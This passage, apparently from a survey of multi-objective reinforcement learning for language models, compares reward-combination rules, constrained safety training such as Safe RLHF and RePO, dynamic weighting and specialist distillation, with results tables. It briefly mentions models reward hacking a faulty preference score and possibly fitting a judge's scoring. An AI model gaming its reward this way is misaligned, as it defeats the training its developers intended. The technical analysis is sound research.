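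Whatever the cause, interference in one model is weak evidence about the combination rule, because the same equal weights can ruin accuracy in one model and improve every objective in another. The training algorithm also matters. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the linear rule caused interference under REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm that Lu and Jiang used for most runs, but not under GRPO. Qwen3-8B also showed interference in the PAPO experiment in the previous section, where an equally weighted sum slightly lowered its accuracy.

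### PAMA's success and failure

PAMA did much better in the tests of He and Maghsudi (2025), in *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models*, who developed it. They start from MGDA's problem but apply it to advantages, which are far cheaper to compute than gradients. They first replace all negative advantages with zero. For a single response with advantages A₁ to Aₙ, the solution then becomes

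combined advantage = min(max(A₁, 0), …, max(Aₙ, 0)).

Under PAMA, a response affects training only if it is better than the baseline on every objective, and its smallest advantage determines the size of the effect. PAMA is therefore a piecewise rule, similar to a gate that requires success on all objectives.

He and Maghsudi trained GPT-2, GPT-2 XL and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, each with one reward for longer text and another for positive sentiment, humour or harmlessness. With GPT-2, PAMA ended with higher scores on both rewards than a fixed weighted sum. With GPT-2 XL, both methods made the text longer, but the weighted sum barely improved humour.

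The weighted sum scored lower on both rewards, which suggests that training had not reached the best policy even for the weights it used. A higher learning rate or a weaker KL penalty might have closed the gap, but different weights alone might not have.

Lu and Jiang's mathematics rewards were harder to satisfy together. A response had to be correct, clear and short, and a wrong answer cannot have a positive advantage for accuracy. A model that starts with 2% accuracy therefore learns nothing from about 98% of its responses. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) describes a similar problem with rewards that require a response to pass every check. But a shortage of correct answers cannot fully explain PAMA's failure, because PAMA also barely changed the instruction-tuned model, which started at 48% accuracy.

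On an instruction-following dataset, the same model wrote responses of the maximum length when trained with PAMA. It scored 0.258 for following the instructions, compared with 0.693 when trained with equal weights. With Tchebycheff, it produced one-token responses on this dataset, although Tchebycheff had been among the best rules for accuracy on the mathematics problems.

### Reward-Decorrelated Policy Optimization on LongCat-Flash

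In *Multi-Objective and Mixed-Reward Reinforcement Learning via Reward-Decorrelated Policy Optimization*, Bai, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a combination rule on LongCat-Flash, a language model from the Chinese company Meituan. They trained the model on mathematics, programming, instruction following and writing in one run, with two or three rewards for each task.

Their method, RDPO, first converts each reward into a position on a bell curve, based on its rank among the rewards for the same prompt and on the gaps between those rewards. It compresses large gaps so that one unusual response cannot dominate the update. It then whitens the results to remove the correlation between rewards, as in the method of Olaleye and colleagues, and adds them with equal weights.

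For two rewards with the same spread and a correlation of ρ, this kind of whitening has a simple effect:

sum after whitening = (A₁ + A₂) / √(1 + ρ).

When a task has two rewards, whitening multiplies the whole advantage by one number and leaves the trade-off between the rewards unchanged. Three of the four tasks had exactly two rewards, so for these whitening mainly changes how much each task counts relative to the others. A task whose rewards have a correlation of 0.5 counts about 18% less than it would without whitening, and one with a correlation of −0.5 counts about 41% more.

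Bai and colleagues also use soft gates of the kind described in the first section. They do not report a run without the gates, so the results concern only normalisation and whitening.

The table gives some of the results for LongCat-Flash, in per cent. The GRPO run added the raw rewards.

| Benchmark | Before training | GRPO | RDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following (IFEval) | 86.1 | 89.5 | 90.4 |
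| Operating procedures (SOP-Maze) | 37.8 | 34.8 | 38.2 |
| Creative writing (ArenaHard) | 70.6 | 82.5 | 89.0 |
| Hard prompts (ArenaHard) | 49.4 | 65.8 | 76.1 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 66.4 | 68.5 | 67.8 |
| Programming (HumanEval+) | 92.7 | 89.0 | 91.5 |

RDPO beat GRPO on 12 of the 14 benchmarks. Training with GRPO lowered the model's scores on eight of them, and training with RDPO lowered its scores on three. Many of these differences are about a percentage point or less, and the comparison seems to use one run of each method. The gains on the ArenaHard prompts are much larger.

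In a trial on a smaller model from the same family, creative writing fell from 30.1% before training to 26.1% with GRPO and 21.5% with RDPO, the opposite of the result on LongCat-Flash. The smaller trial also included GDPO, which normalises each reward separately. RDPO beat GDPO on six of seven benchmarks, including instruction following, scoring 83.6% to GDPO's 78.6%. Bai and colleagues did not test GDPO on the large model, so separate normalisation alone might account for much of the gain there.

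Whitening has not helped consistently elsewhere, since Olaleye and colleagues' version did not improve accuracy on new prompts.

### Whether the weighted sums had well-chosen weights

Most of these studies spent more effort on the new rule than on the weights of the sum they compared it with.

| Study | Weighted sum used for comparison |
|---|---|
| Xin and colleagues | Nine splits, each with six learning rates |
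| Kurin and colleagues | Equal weights with tuned regularisation |
| Lu and Jiang | Equal weights, plus three unequal sets on one dataset |
| He and Maghsudi | One fixed sum in each experiment |
| Bai and colleagues | Raw rewards added with equal weights |

The lack of tuning weakens the evidence against weighted sums, because equal weights are only one choice and there is usually no reason to expect them to be the best. It does not affect Kurin and colleagues' conclusion, because the sum did well without tuning.

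Lu and Jiang tested unequal weights only once, on the instruction-following dataset, where the helpfulness score was just the number of words divided by 150, capped at 1. Raising the weight on helpfulness from 0.33 to 0.45 increased its score from 0.715 to 0.954, while the score for following instructions fell from 0.693 to 0.626. Conciseness rose slightly, from 0.904 to 0.923.

The three scores added up to 2.50 with unequal weights and 2.31 with equal ones, even though equal weights train the model to maximise this sum. COVER's total was 2.33. These totals are not strictly comparable, because each run measured conciseness against its own earlier responses. COVER scored highest of the weightings in this test for following instructions, at 0.714, but its lead over equal weights was within the variation between runs.

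A comparison that gives every rule the same settings can still favour one rule by chance. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* uses shared settings to compare several ways of adding rubric scores, with three runs of each. Xin and colleagues found that the ranking of methods on a set of face photographs depended heavily on the learning rate. In their translation experiments, switching among only three widely spaced learning rates caused six to seven times as much variation in the results as changing the random seed. Repeated runs at one setting can therefore make a small lead look more reliable than it is.

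## Experiments that treat safety as a constraint

Designers may be able to say how much harm is acceptable even if they cannot say how much weight safety should have. In constrained training, they set a limit on harm and the algorithm finds the weight. In several experiments, this has performed better than training with the fixed weights that researchers tried. However, the limit usually applies to average harm, so a model can meet it and still give many unsafe answers.

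### How training finds the weight

Let r be a response's helpfulness score and c its harm score, often called its cost. The designer wants to maximise E[r] subject to E[c] ≤ d, where d is the limit. The Lagrangian method combines the two into

L = E[r] − λ(E[c] − d)

and alternates between two steps:

1. Hold the multiplier λ still and update the model to raise L. Since λd is the same for every policy, this means training on the reward r − λc.
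2. Measure the model's average harm and change the multiplier to max(0, λ + η × (average harm − d)), where η is a step size.

With a limit of 0.10 and η = 0.5, an average harm of 0.30 raises λ by 0.10, and an average of 0.06 lowers it by 0.02. If harm stays below the limit for long enough, λ reaches zero and the model trains on helpfulness alone.

Each update trains on a weighted sum, so a developer could in theory get the same model by fixing λ at the right value from the start. This requires that all randomised policies are available and that at least one of them meets every limit with room to spare (Slater's condition). Some λ then exists for which the best policy within the limits also has the highest weighted sum. With a KL penalty, each λ has only one best policy, so the two methods have the same solution. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via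 Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) gives the same exponential formula for this policy as before.

Without the penalty, a limit can decide between policies that a weighted sum scores equally. In the earlier example of full answers and refusals, requiring an average safety of at least 0.5 selects the half-and-half mixture. If shared parameters make parts of the Pareto front curve inward, there may be no fixed weight that gives the constrained solution. The Lagrangian method can also have difficulty there, because each of its updates uses a weighted sum.

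### Safe RLHF and fixed weights

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, applied this method to Alpaca-7B, an early open chat model. Their annotators labelled a response safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. They then ranked responses twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. They agreed 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, compared with 62% when they gave a single overall preference.

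A reward model was trained on the helpfulness rankings, and a cost model was trained on the harm rankings and the safety labels. Rankings alone don't set a zero point for the harm scores, so training also used the labels to push the scores of unsafe responses above zero and those of safe responses below it.

Dai and colleagues ran three rounds of data collection and training. From the second round, they added prompts that researchers had written to provoke unsafe answers. The share of harmful responses on the evaluation prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and human judges found the final model much more helpful than the original. The new data and the constraint both contributed, so these figures do not measure the effect of the constraint alone.

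A separate test compared the constraint with fixed weights, an approach that Dai and colleagues call reward shaping. They trained models on r − νc with ν set to 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100, and GPT-4 compared each model's answers with the original model's. Weights of 0.5 or less and of 5 or more improved one objective at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance but still did worse than the constraint. Most studies in the previous section tuned their weighted sums less than this. But only two of the seven weights fell in the useful range, and a small change in weight can change the result a lot, so a weight between 1 and 2 may have done better.

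In *Safety as a Budget*, Han (2026) tested whether a fixed weight could match a constrained run. Han trained a 2-billion-parameter model that reads images and text, with a limit of 10% each on harmful answers to harmful requests and refusals of harmless ones. The multiplier for harm rose to about 2 and then settled near 1.4. On held-out prompts, 7.6% of the answers were harmful, compared with 12.2% without the limits.

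When Han fixed the weight at 2 from the start, harm was 8.1%, statistically indistinguishable from the constrained run. With the weight fixed at 1.42, harm was 12.0%. Han concludes that a weight that works can be found only from the multiplier's path. But each fixed weight had a single run, and two repeats of the constrained run gave 5.1% and 9.8%, so chance may explain part of the difference between the weights. The weight that works also depended on the scoring model. With a different scorer, a fixed weight of 2 gave 9.7% harm, while a constraint with corrected scores gave 7.1%.

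### Why an average limit can miss unsafe answers

Dai and colleagues first formulated their constraint to require every response to be safe. They replaced it with a limit on the average harm score because reinforcement learning could not easily guarantee the stricter version. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call the resulting weakness "safety compensation". For example, two responses with harm scores of −1.0 and +0.8 average −0.1, which meets a limit of 0 even though the second response is unsafe.

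Very safe responses can offset harmful ones only if they earn credit beyond being safe. If each response scores 0 or 1 for harm, the average is the share of harmful responses, and a limit of 0.10 allows one in ten. Han's limits work roughly this way because the scores are probabilities of harm. Such a limit prevents this offsetting but doesn't account for how severe each violation is.

Rectified Policy Optimization, or RePO, keeps the graded score but replaces c with max(c, 0). In the example, the average rises from −0.1 to 0.4, so the penalty stays active. The reward becomes

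r − λ × max(c, 0)

which is r for a safe response and r − λc for an unsafe one. This is a piecewise rule, but unlike Llama 2's switch it has no jump at the border, so a safer response never earns less than an equally helpful one that is more harmful. The multiplier rises with the average violation and never falls, up to a cap. The penalty can make violations rare but cannot rule them out.

Peng and colleagues compared RePO with Safe RLHF on two models. The table gives the average harm score and the share of safe responses, both according to the cost model. It also gives the share of safe responses according to GPT-4, on a partly different set of prompts, and the change in the helpfulness score.

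| Starting model | Training | Average harm | Safe (cost model) | Safe (GPT-4) | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% | – |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% | −0.71 |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% | +1.01 |
| Llama3.2-3B | None | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% | – |
| Llama3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% | −1.20 |
| Llama3.2-3B | RePO | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% | +0.16 |

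The smaller model shows compensation clearly. After Safe RLHF, its average harm was far below zero, yet the cost model rated almost a quarter of its responses unsafe. RePO also reached a lower average, so a stricter limit might have closed part of the safety gap, though it would probably not have closed the gap in helpfulness.

Other rules also apply to single responses. In the safe-completion reward of Yuan and colleagues at OpenAI, nothing can make up for a severe violation. *Every Sample Counts* (2026) applies a similar idea to supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns from example answers. The method gives each example its own constraint and penalizes any relaxation of it.

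*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) instead constrains the whole distribution of harm scores. Its method, RAD, sorts the scores of the trained model and of the starting model, compares them rank by rank and requires a minimum total improvement. The designer can give more weight to the most harmful ranks. In tests on a 3-billion-parameter model, the cost model rated 93% of responses safe after Safe RLHF, 92% after RAD with equal weights and 97% after RAD with all the weight on the most harmful ranks. The last version was less helpful than Safe RLHF.

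RAD's total counts only the ranks at which the model has improved. With equal weights, a large improvement among already safe responses can therefore make up for worse responses at the harmful end. This may be why the equally weighted version did no better than Safe RLHF.

### Testing the limit on held-out prompts

A model's measured harm can also fall below the limit by luck. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, address this with a method called HC-RLHF. They set some prompts aside and train the model under a stricter constraint, which adds a margin for uncertainty to the average harm. They then compute an upper bound from the model's responses to the held-out prompts:

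upper bound = average harm + t × s / √m

where m is the number of responses, s is the standard deviation of their harm scores, and t depends on the chosen confidence. For 90% confidence and a large sample, t is about 1.28. If the bound is above the limit, the method returns no model.

If a model's harm scores average −0.2 with a standard deviation of 5, and the limit is 0, the model fails with 400 test responses because the bound is +0.12. It passes with 4,000 because the bound falls to −0.10.

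Chittepu and colleagues prove that, at 90% confidence, the method returns a model whose true average exceeds the limit at most 10% of the time. The proof assumes that the sample average follows a normal distribution and that users' prompts resemble the test prompts. The guarantee covers only the average, so a model that alternated between scores of −1.0 and +0.8 would pass a large enough test. The limit is also hard to interpret because Chittepu and colleagues trained their cost model only on comparisons, without the safety labels that Dai and colleagues used, so a score of 0 doesn't mark the border between safe and unsafe.

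In 30 runs at 90% confidence, every model passed the test and none exceeded the limit in a larger evaluation. Chittepu and colleagues also tried five limits between 0 and −12, with one run for each. HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest.

On 100 further prompts, GPT-4 rated HC-RLHF's response less harmful 46% of the time and Safe RLHF's 29%. It rated HC-RLHF's response more helpful 55% of the time and Safe RLHF's 30%. HC-RLHF's test only accepts or rejects a finished model, so any gains must come from the stricter constraint during training. Lowering the limit in Safe RLHF might have had a similar effect.

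### Errors in the harm score

A constant error in the harm scores affects a constraint or a gate, but not a weighted sum. Han shows that if a scorer overstates the rate of harm by b, a multiplier that settles will hold the true rate b below the limit.

One of Han's scorers measured an 18% refusal rate on harmless requests when the true rate was 2%. With that 16-point error, the model could meet the 10% limit only if its true rate were about −6%, which is impossible. The multiplier for refusals therefore kept rising and discouraged the model from refusing, even though it rarely refused harmless requests.

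Han corrected the scores with a curve fitted to a few hundred responses that a stronger model had labelled. The table gives averages over three runs.

| Training | Harmful answers | Refusals of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO without limits | 8.9% | 1.3% |
| Limits with uncorrected scores | 7.6% | 2.7% |
| Limits with corrected scores | 4.8% | 4.0% |

The refusal rates come from only 100 prompts, but they suggest that the improvement in safety had a small drawback. To confirm that the level of the scores was responsible, Han also distorted another scorer's probabilities without changing their order. Raising them to the power 0.3, which makes them larger, drove both multipliers to their cap of 10. Cubing them, which makes them smaller, switched the harm penalty off, and harm was no lower than without limits.

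Such a correction preserves the order of the scores, so it cannot help when a scorer rates safe responses as more harmful than unsafe ones. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) found that Safe RLHF's cost model reacted to keywords. For example, the model rated as unsafe a response that told a novelist that a character could not pick a lock without a lockpick and should call a locksmith. In a sample of 1,000 responses from Safe RLHF, human experts confirmed at least 714 as safe, but the cost model had marked only 86 of those as safe. Dai and colleagues had measured the cost model's accuracy at about 86% on their own data, so the choice of prompts may explain part of the discrepancy.

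Pandit and colleagues trained a cost model directly on safe and unsafe labels. They also replaced the moving multiplier with a fixed penalty, λ × max(average harm − d, 0), which applies only while average harm is above the limit d. Human judges found the resulting model's answer less harmful on 677 of 1,172 prompts and Safe RLHF's less harmful on 455. The comparison does not show which change helped, because both were made together. The penalty still depends on average harm, so harmless answers can offset harmful ones.

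### Multipliers that overshoot or have no effect

The multiplier keeps rising for as long as the model exceeds the limit, so it is at its highest just as the model comes into line. The model then becomes safer than it needs to be, the multiplier falls too far, and harm rises again. Li and colleagues illustrate the problem with a simple game in which one player changes x to raise the product xy and the other changes y to lower it. With step size α, the updates are

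x ← x + αy and y ← y − αx.

Each round multiplies the distance from the balance point (0, 0) by √(1 + α²), so the players spiral outwards. The average of all the rounds may still be close to the balance point, but a developer releases the last version of the model, not an average of all the versions.

Li and colleagues propose updates that extrapolate the latest trend. If harm exceeds the limit by 0.30 in one round and by 0.20 in the next, the multiplier responds as if the excess were 2 × 0.20 − 0.30 = 0.10. Alpaca-7B trained this way scored higher on both helpfulness and safety than it did when trained with ordinary updates. Li and colleagues deliberately chose step sizes large enough to destabilise the ordinary method, so the gain may be smaller with smaller steps.

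GRPO can also cancel the multiplier's effect. On harmful prompts, Han's reward without score correction is 1 − (1 + λ)p, where p is the probability of harm. Dividing by the group's standard deviation removes the factor 1 + λ, as it removed small weights in the earlier examples. In runs with this division and corrected scores, the multiplier rose to between 3.2 and 4.7, but harm averaged 10.2%, no lower than in runs without limits. Han got the best results by normalising each score separately before applying the multipliers, a method proposed in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026).

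Even when the multiplier works, the limit does not reliably predict the final harm rate. Han tried limits of 20%, 10% and 5% on harmful answers, and the harm rates on held-out prompts were 12.0%, 7.6% and 6.5%. With the 20% limit, the multiplier returned to zero and the result was about the same as with no limit. With the 5% limit, the model had not yet met the limit on the training prompts when training ended after 80 steps.

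### Constraints compared with products and weighted sums

Girgis and colleagues compared all three approaches by training a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model to plan a car's path. The benchmark's score is a product that is zero if the car causes a collision or breaks another basic rule, and otherwise depends on qualities such as progress and comfort. The target for the constrained version was to satisfy each of three safety rules 99% of the time. All the trained versions in the table used GRPO, and the weighted-sum and constrained versions also used separate normalisation.

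| Training reward | Score on real scenes | Score on synthetic scenes |
|---|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | 0.651 | 0.444 |
| Benchmark's own product | 0.612 | 0.381 |
| Weighted sum, equal weights | 0.490 | 0.370 |
| Weighted sum, hand-tuned weights | 0.623 | 0.385 |
| Constraints | 0.774 | 0.516 |

Training on the product lowered the score it was meant to raise. When every path in a group breaks a rule, they all earn zero, and the model cannot learn that one path broke fewer rules than another. Separate constraints preserve that information and also let the weights change. The multiplier for staying on the road rose first, and the one for avoiding collisions rose later, as collisions became more common. Girgis and colleagues tried only two sets of fixed weights, so a better set may exist.

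They also trained language models on school mathematics problems, with brevity as the main reward and correctness, format and whole-number answers as constraints. They compared this method with GDPO, which normalises each reward separately. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the constraints raised accuracy from 62.9% to 71.2% at almost the same length, so longer reasoning does not explain the gain. With a 7-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose from 76.8% to 88.7%, but the average response grew from 127 tokens to 257. At that size, a larger weight on correctness might have worked as well.

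## Experiments that change the weights over time or train objectives separately

A developer can change the weights during training, introduce the objectives one after another, or train separate models on them and combine the results. These methods can keep one reward from dominating another, but someone still has to choose the trade-off. It is unclear whether they outperform a well-chosen fixed sum, because most experiments compared them with equal weights or a few hand-picked sets of weights.

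| Approach | Difficulty it can remove | What still decides the trade-off | Training runs for n objectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving weights | One set of weights has to suit every phase of training | The rule that moves the weights, and the scale of each reward | One |
| Objectives in sequence | The model has to learn everything at once | The order and length of the stages, and the mixture in the last one | One, in several stages |
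| Specialists distilled into one model | An easy reward crowds out a hard one | The mixture of examples or teachers | n, plus one to combine them |
| Averaged parameters | Each new trade-off needs a new run | The proportions of the average | n |
| Weights as an input | Each new trade-off needs a new run | The weights that someone enters at the time of use | One, covering many weights |

### Weights that respond to progress

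The Lagrangian method and COVER, both described earlier, move the weights toward targets that the designer sets. In *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) propose two rules for changing the weights without such targets. They tested the rules mainly by training Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems, with rewards of 0 or 1 for accuracy, conciseness and clarity.

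One rule starts from weights that the user chooses. After each update, it measures how much the model's new scores add to the hypervolume of the best checkpoints so far. In the next update, it multiplies every response's total reward by

0.5 + 1.5 × tanh(added hypervolume).

The factor is 0.5 if the model has made no progress and approaches 2 after a large gain. It is the same for every objective, so it changes the size of the update but not the trade-off between objectives. Under standard GRPO, it should not change the size of the update either, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the factor.

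Lu and colleagues compared this rule with fixed weights in nine settings (three sets of weights under each of three training algorithms). It improved accuracy, length and clarity together in four settings, and accuracy changed by less than two points in all nine. One of the four used GRPO, which suggests that chance can produce differences of this size.

The other rule needs no preferences from the user. It starts with equal weights, computes the gradient gᵢ of each objective, and updates

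wᵢ ← wᵢ × exp(c × gᵢ · (g₁ + … + gₙ))

before rescaling the weights to add up to 1. The constant c sets the speed. An objective gains weight if its own gradient is long, which the researchers take as a sign that the model still has much to learn, or if improving it also improves the others. In the earlier example of two gradients at right angles, one three times as long as the other, the products are 9 and 1. With c = 0.1 the weights move from 0.5 each to 0.69 and 0.31, whereas MGDA favours the short gradient. The gradient rule also depends on the scale of the rewards. Doubling a reward doubles its gradient, so a designer who picks the scales has already influenced the trade-off.

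In the experiment, the weight on conciseness soon fell to about 0.2, and most of the weight it lost went to accuracy. The table gives results under GRPO, averaged over the Pareto-optimal checkpoints of each run. Fixed weights are listed in the order accuracy, conciseness, clarity.

| Weights | Accuracy | Response length (tokens) | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient rule | 0.836 | 650 | 0.980 |
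| Fixed: 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.836 | 831 | 0.948 |
| Fixed: equal | 0.830 | 861 | 0.960 |
| Fixed: 0.25, 0.375, 0.375 | 0.835 | 842 | 0.950 |
| Fixed: 0.25, 0.375, 0.375, with the settings of the hypervolume experiment | 0.837 | 650 | 0.970 |

The gradient rule beats the three fixed sums trained with the same settings, mostly because its answers are shorter. But the last row, from the researchers' other experiment, is almost identical to the first. The two experiments differ in their learning-rate schedule and in how tightly they limit each update, so the settings mattered about as much as the rule. The pattern is the same with REINFORCE, where the gradient rule reached 80.2% accuracy with 1,202 tokens and equal fixed weights under the other settings reached 79.8% with 872.

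Lu and colleagues argue that fixed weights cannot reach the non-convex parts of the Pareto front and that moving weights can. But if the weights settle, the model finishes training on a fixed sum, which has the same limitation. Their proof shows that no weight grows without limit relative to another, but it doesn't show that the model ends on a better trade-off. The method also seems to help least when the objectives conflict most, since they report that neither rule helped much with Ministral-8B or Llama-3.1-8B, for which shortening answers reduced accuracy.

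### Moving weight away from mastered objectives

*SAW* starts from the observation that a model learns its objectives at different speeds. In its tool-calling experiment, correctness levelled off after 25 to 30 steps, while the format reward was only beginning to rise. The paper argues that the remaining differences in a nearly mastered reward are mostly noise, which fixed weights keep feeding into the updates. It therefore sets each weight from the reward's coefficient of variation (CV), its standard deviation divided by its mean over the whole batch:

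w_k = CV_k / (CV₁ + … + CV_n).

The next table adapts an example from the paper, treating four responses as the whole batch.

| Response | Nearly mastered reward | Reward the model is starting to learn | Advantage, equal weights | Advantage, SAW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.94 | 0.04 | 0 | +1.73 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0 | +1.63 | −0.56 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.97 | 0 | −0.82 | −0.58 |

With equal weights, the only response that shows the new skill gets an advantage of zero. The coefficient of variation is about 1.73 for the new skill's reward and 0.02 for the other reward, so SAW gives the new skill 99% of the weight.

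For a reward of 0 or 1 that a model earns with probability p, the CV is √((1 − p)/p). If answers are correct 30% of the time and brief 90% of the time, correctness gets 82% of the weight, which could keep an easy brevity reward from dominating training. The rule suits safety less well, because a safety check that 99% of responses pass would get only 6% of the weight alongside the same correctness reward, even though the remaining 1% may be real violations rather than noise. The designer can prevent this by multiplying SAW's weights by fixed priorities, but then has to choose those priorities.

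The CV also depends on each score's zero point. Adding 3 to every score leaves the standard deviation unchanged but raises the mean, so the weight falls. *SAW* subtracts the lowest possible score first, but a reward model trained on comparisons has no known minimum.

On the Berkeley tool-use test, SAW beat equal weights under GRPO by 1.0 points with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and by 0.1 points with a 3-billion-parameter model. Under GDPO, the gains were 0.2 and 1.0 points respectively. In a summarisation experiment, SAW raised the combined total of two scores, each out of 10, from 18.20 to 18.80 under GRPO and from 18.80 to 19.07 under GDPO. The same judge model and rubric produced both the training rewards and the test scores, so some of this gain may come from fitting the judge's scoring.

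These gains are small, and the experiments included no unequal fixed weights. SAW's clearest advantage is its speed. It added less than 3% to the time for each training step, whereas the gradient rule of Lu and colleagues added 159% to 189% with only two rewards. SAW also scored slightly higher than that rule in all six comparisons.

### Preference rewards at the end of training

A schedule changes which rewards are active instead of adjusting their sizes. *DeepSeek-R1* describes a final reinforcement learning stage of 1,700 steps, in which DeepSeek used general prompts and learned preference rewards only for the last 400. DeepSeek's stated reason is that longer training on those rewards may lead to reward hacking, as it did in the run described earlier. Using the rewards briefly limits how far the model can exploit a faulty score, but it doesn't correct the score or settle how much weight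 helpfulness should have.

The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) offers a different explanation, that preference rewards become usable only once earlier stages have made the model's reasoning robust. DeepSeek's results show how the scores changed from stage to stage, but they cannot confirm this explanation because DeepSeek reports no run with preference rewards from the start.

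| Stage | Mathematics (AIME) | Instruction following (IFEval) | User preference (AlpacaEval 2.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on a few thousand examples | 59.0 | 71.7 | 50.1 |
| Reinforcement learning on reasoning | 74.0 | 72.0 | 55.8 |
| Fine-tuning on about 800,000 examples | 78.1 | 78.1 | 62.1 |
| Reinforcement learning on reasoning and general prompts | 79.8 | 83.3 | 87.6 |

The last stage raised the preference score by 25 points with no loss in mathematics. But DeepSeek kept training on reasoning problems during that stage, so the result does not show that abilities from earlier stages last without further training. To produce the model in the third row, DeepSeek went back to the base model rather than simply continuing from the second row, and fine-tuned it on a new dataset that included reasoning examples from the second-stage model.

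According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Alibaba's larger Qwen 3 models and Xiaomi's MiMo 7B followed much the same recipe. Using stages limits a flawed or distracting reward to part of the run. But the designer has to choose how long each stage lasts, and that length works much like a weight, since every extra step on preference rewards moves the model further toward what they favor. The stages also have to run in order, so testing a change to an early stage means repeating the later ones.

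### Later training that undoes earlier training

An objective left out of a training stage has a weight of zero in that stage, so no reward corrects a decline in performance on it. Microsoft AI saw this in the last stage of training MAI-Thinking-1, which aimed to improve safety, style and the handling of acceptable requests. Performance on complex reasoning slowly fell unless the training mixture kept a small share of science, mathematics and coding problems and allowed responses of up to 128,000 tokens. The company gives no figures for the decline.

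Chen, Ou and colleagues (2026) note in *Counteraction-Aware Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation for General Capability Recovery with Domain Preservation* that specialising a model in one domain often weakens its earlier general abilities. Microsoft AI likewise found that fine-tuning on reasoning examples could make its model lose the ability to handle long texts, and mixed in earlier training data to prevent this.

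Some pairs of objectives do not interfere with each other. When Microsoft AI trained a model to use tools and edit software, adding science and mathematics problems stabilised the training and improved the model's results on the tool and software tasks. The software tasks neither helped nor harmed its performance in science and mathematics. A developer therefore has to test which earlier objectives need to stay in the mixture and what weight to give each.

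### Specialists distilled into one model

Training separate models avoids the problem of ordering the objectives. Microsoft AI trained three specialists from the same starting model: one for science, mathematics and competitive programming, one for software engineering and tool use, and one for helpfulness and safety. It then fine-tuned a single model to imitate their responses, a process called distillation, before the short final stage of reinforcement learning.

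| Ability | Share of examples | Share of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Science, mathematics and coding | 56% | 89% |
| Software engineering and tool use | 11% | 9% |
| Helpfulness and safety | 33% | 2% |

The company tried several mixtures and judged the results with benchmarks and human evaluations. It found that it needed to balance the share of examples, and that the small share of tokens did not harm helpfulness or safety. The mixture thus replaced the weights between domains. Within the helpfulness and safety specialist, several rewards still applied to the same response, so the company used its gates and priorities there. The company says it trained specialists so that teams could work in parallel, and it reports no comparison with joint training.

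Other developers let the student model write its own responses and have the specialists grade them token by token. In the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), from Xiaomi, the signal for each token is

log(teacher's probability / student's probability).

If the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the student gives it 0.2, the token scores +1.10. If the teacher gives it 0.1 and the student 0.4, it scores −1.39. Every token gets its own signal, unlike in GRPO. Each prompt goes to the teacher for its domain, so no formula has to combine two teachers. *MOPD-Router* (2026) lists GLM-5, DeepSeek-V4, Kimi K3 and Nemotron-Cascade 2 among the other models whose developers have adopted this method.

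*M3OPD-Reasoner* (2026) argues that when a model trains on all domains at once, merging its abilities competes with strengthening its reasoning. In its experiments, a student trained only to match three teachers did as well as or better than a model trained on the mixture of domains. But the teachers' quality limits what the student can gain from them. The paper therefore adds reinforcement learning on the mixture afterwards, which can take the student past that limit but brings back a joint reward.

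### Specialists for rewards on the same response

Sending each prompt to one teacher doesn't help when two rewards apply to the same response. *SMOPD* (Wang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) uses GDPO to train a specialist for each reward, with a weight of 0.9 on that reward and 0.1 on the other. A student then writes responses, and training moves its probabilities at each token toward the average of the two specialists' probabilities. A second term trains the student on the equally weighted sum of the two rewards.

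The motivation is that some rewards rarely vary. If the format score is the same for every response in seven of eight groups, GDPO can learn about format from only one group, even with equal weights. The table shows the results of training Qwen2.5-1.5B to call tools. The first two result columns come from 80 test prompts, and the last from a separate benchmark.

| Training | Accuracy reward (−3 to 3) | Correct format | API-Bank accuracy |
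|---|---|---|---|
| GDPO, equal weights | 1.761 | 8.8% | 83.6% |
| GDPO, 0.9 on accuracy | 1.779 | 1.2% | 80.9% |
| GDPO, 0.9 on format | 1.771 | 97.5% | 80.2% |
| SMOPD | 1.765 | 97.5% | 87.1% |

A single run with different fixed weights solved the format problem without lowering the accuracy reward. Wang and colleagues object that such a model has trained on a deliberately skewed objective, but it scored as well as the merged student on their main test. SMOPD showed an extra benefit on API-Bank, but on the Berkeley test it scored 70.7%, below the 72.6% for equal weights.

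Equal weights do not always fail so badly. With a 3-billion-parameter model, plain GRPO reached 97.5% correct format and a slightly higher total reward than SMOPD. Liu and colleagues had reached about 80% with equal weights on a similar task, using a model of the smaller size.

The better evidence for SMOPD comes from helpfulness and harmlessness, where the specialists used weights of 0.7 and 0.3. These are average scores for Qwen2.5-7B.

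| Training | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| GDPO, equal weights | 4.990 | 6.006 |
| Helpfulness specialist | 5.153 | 5.848 |
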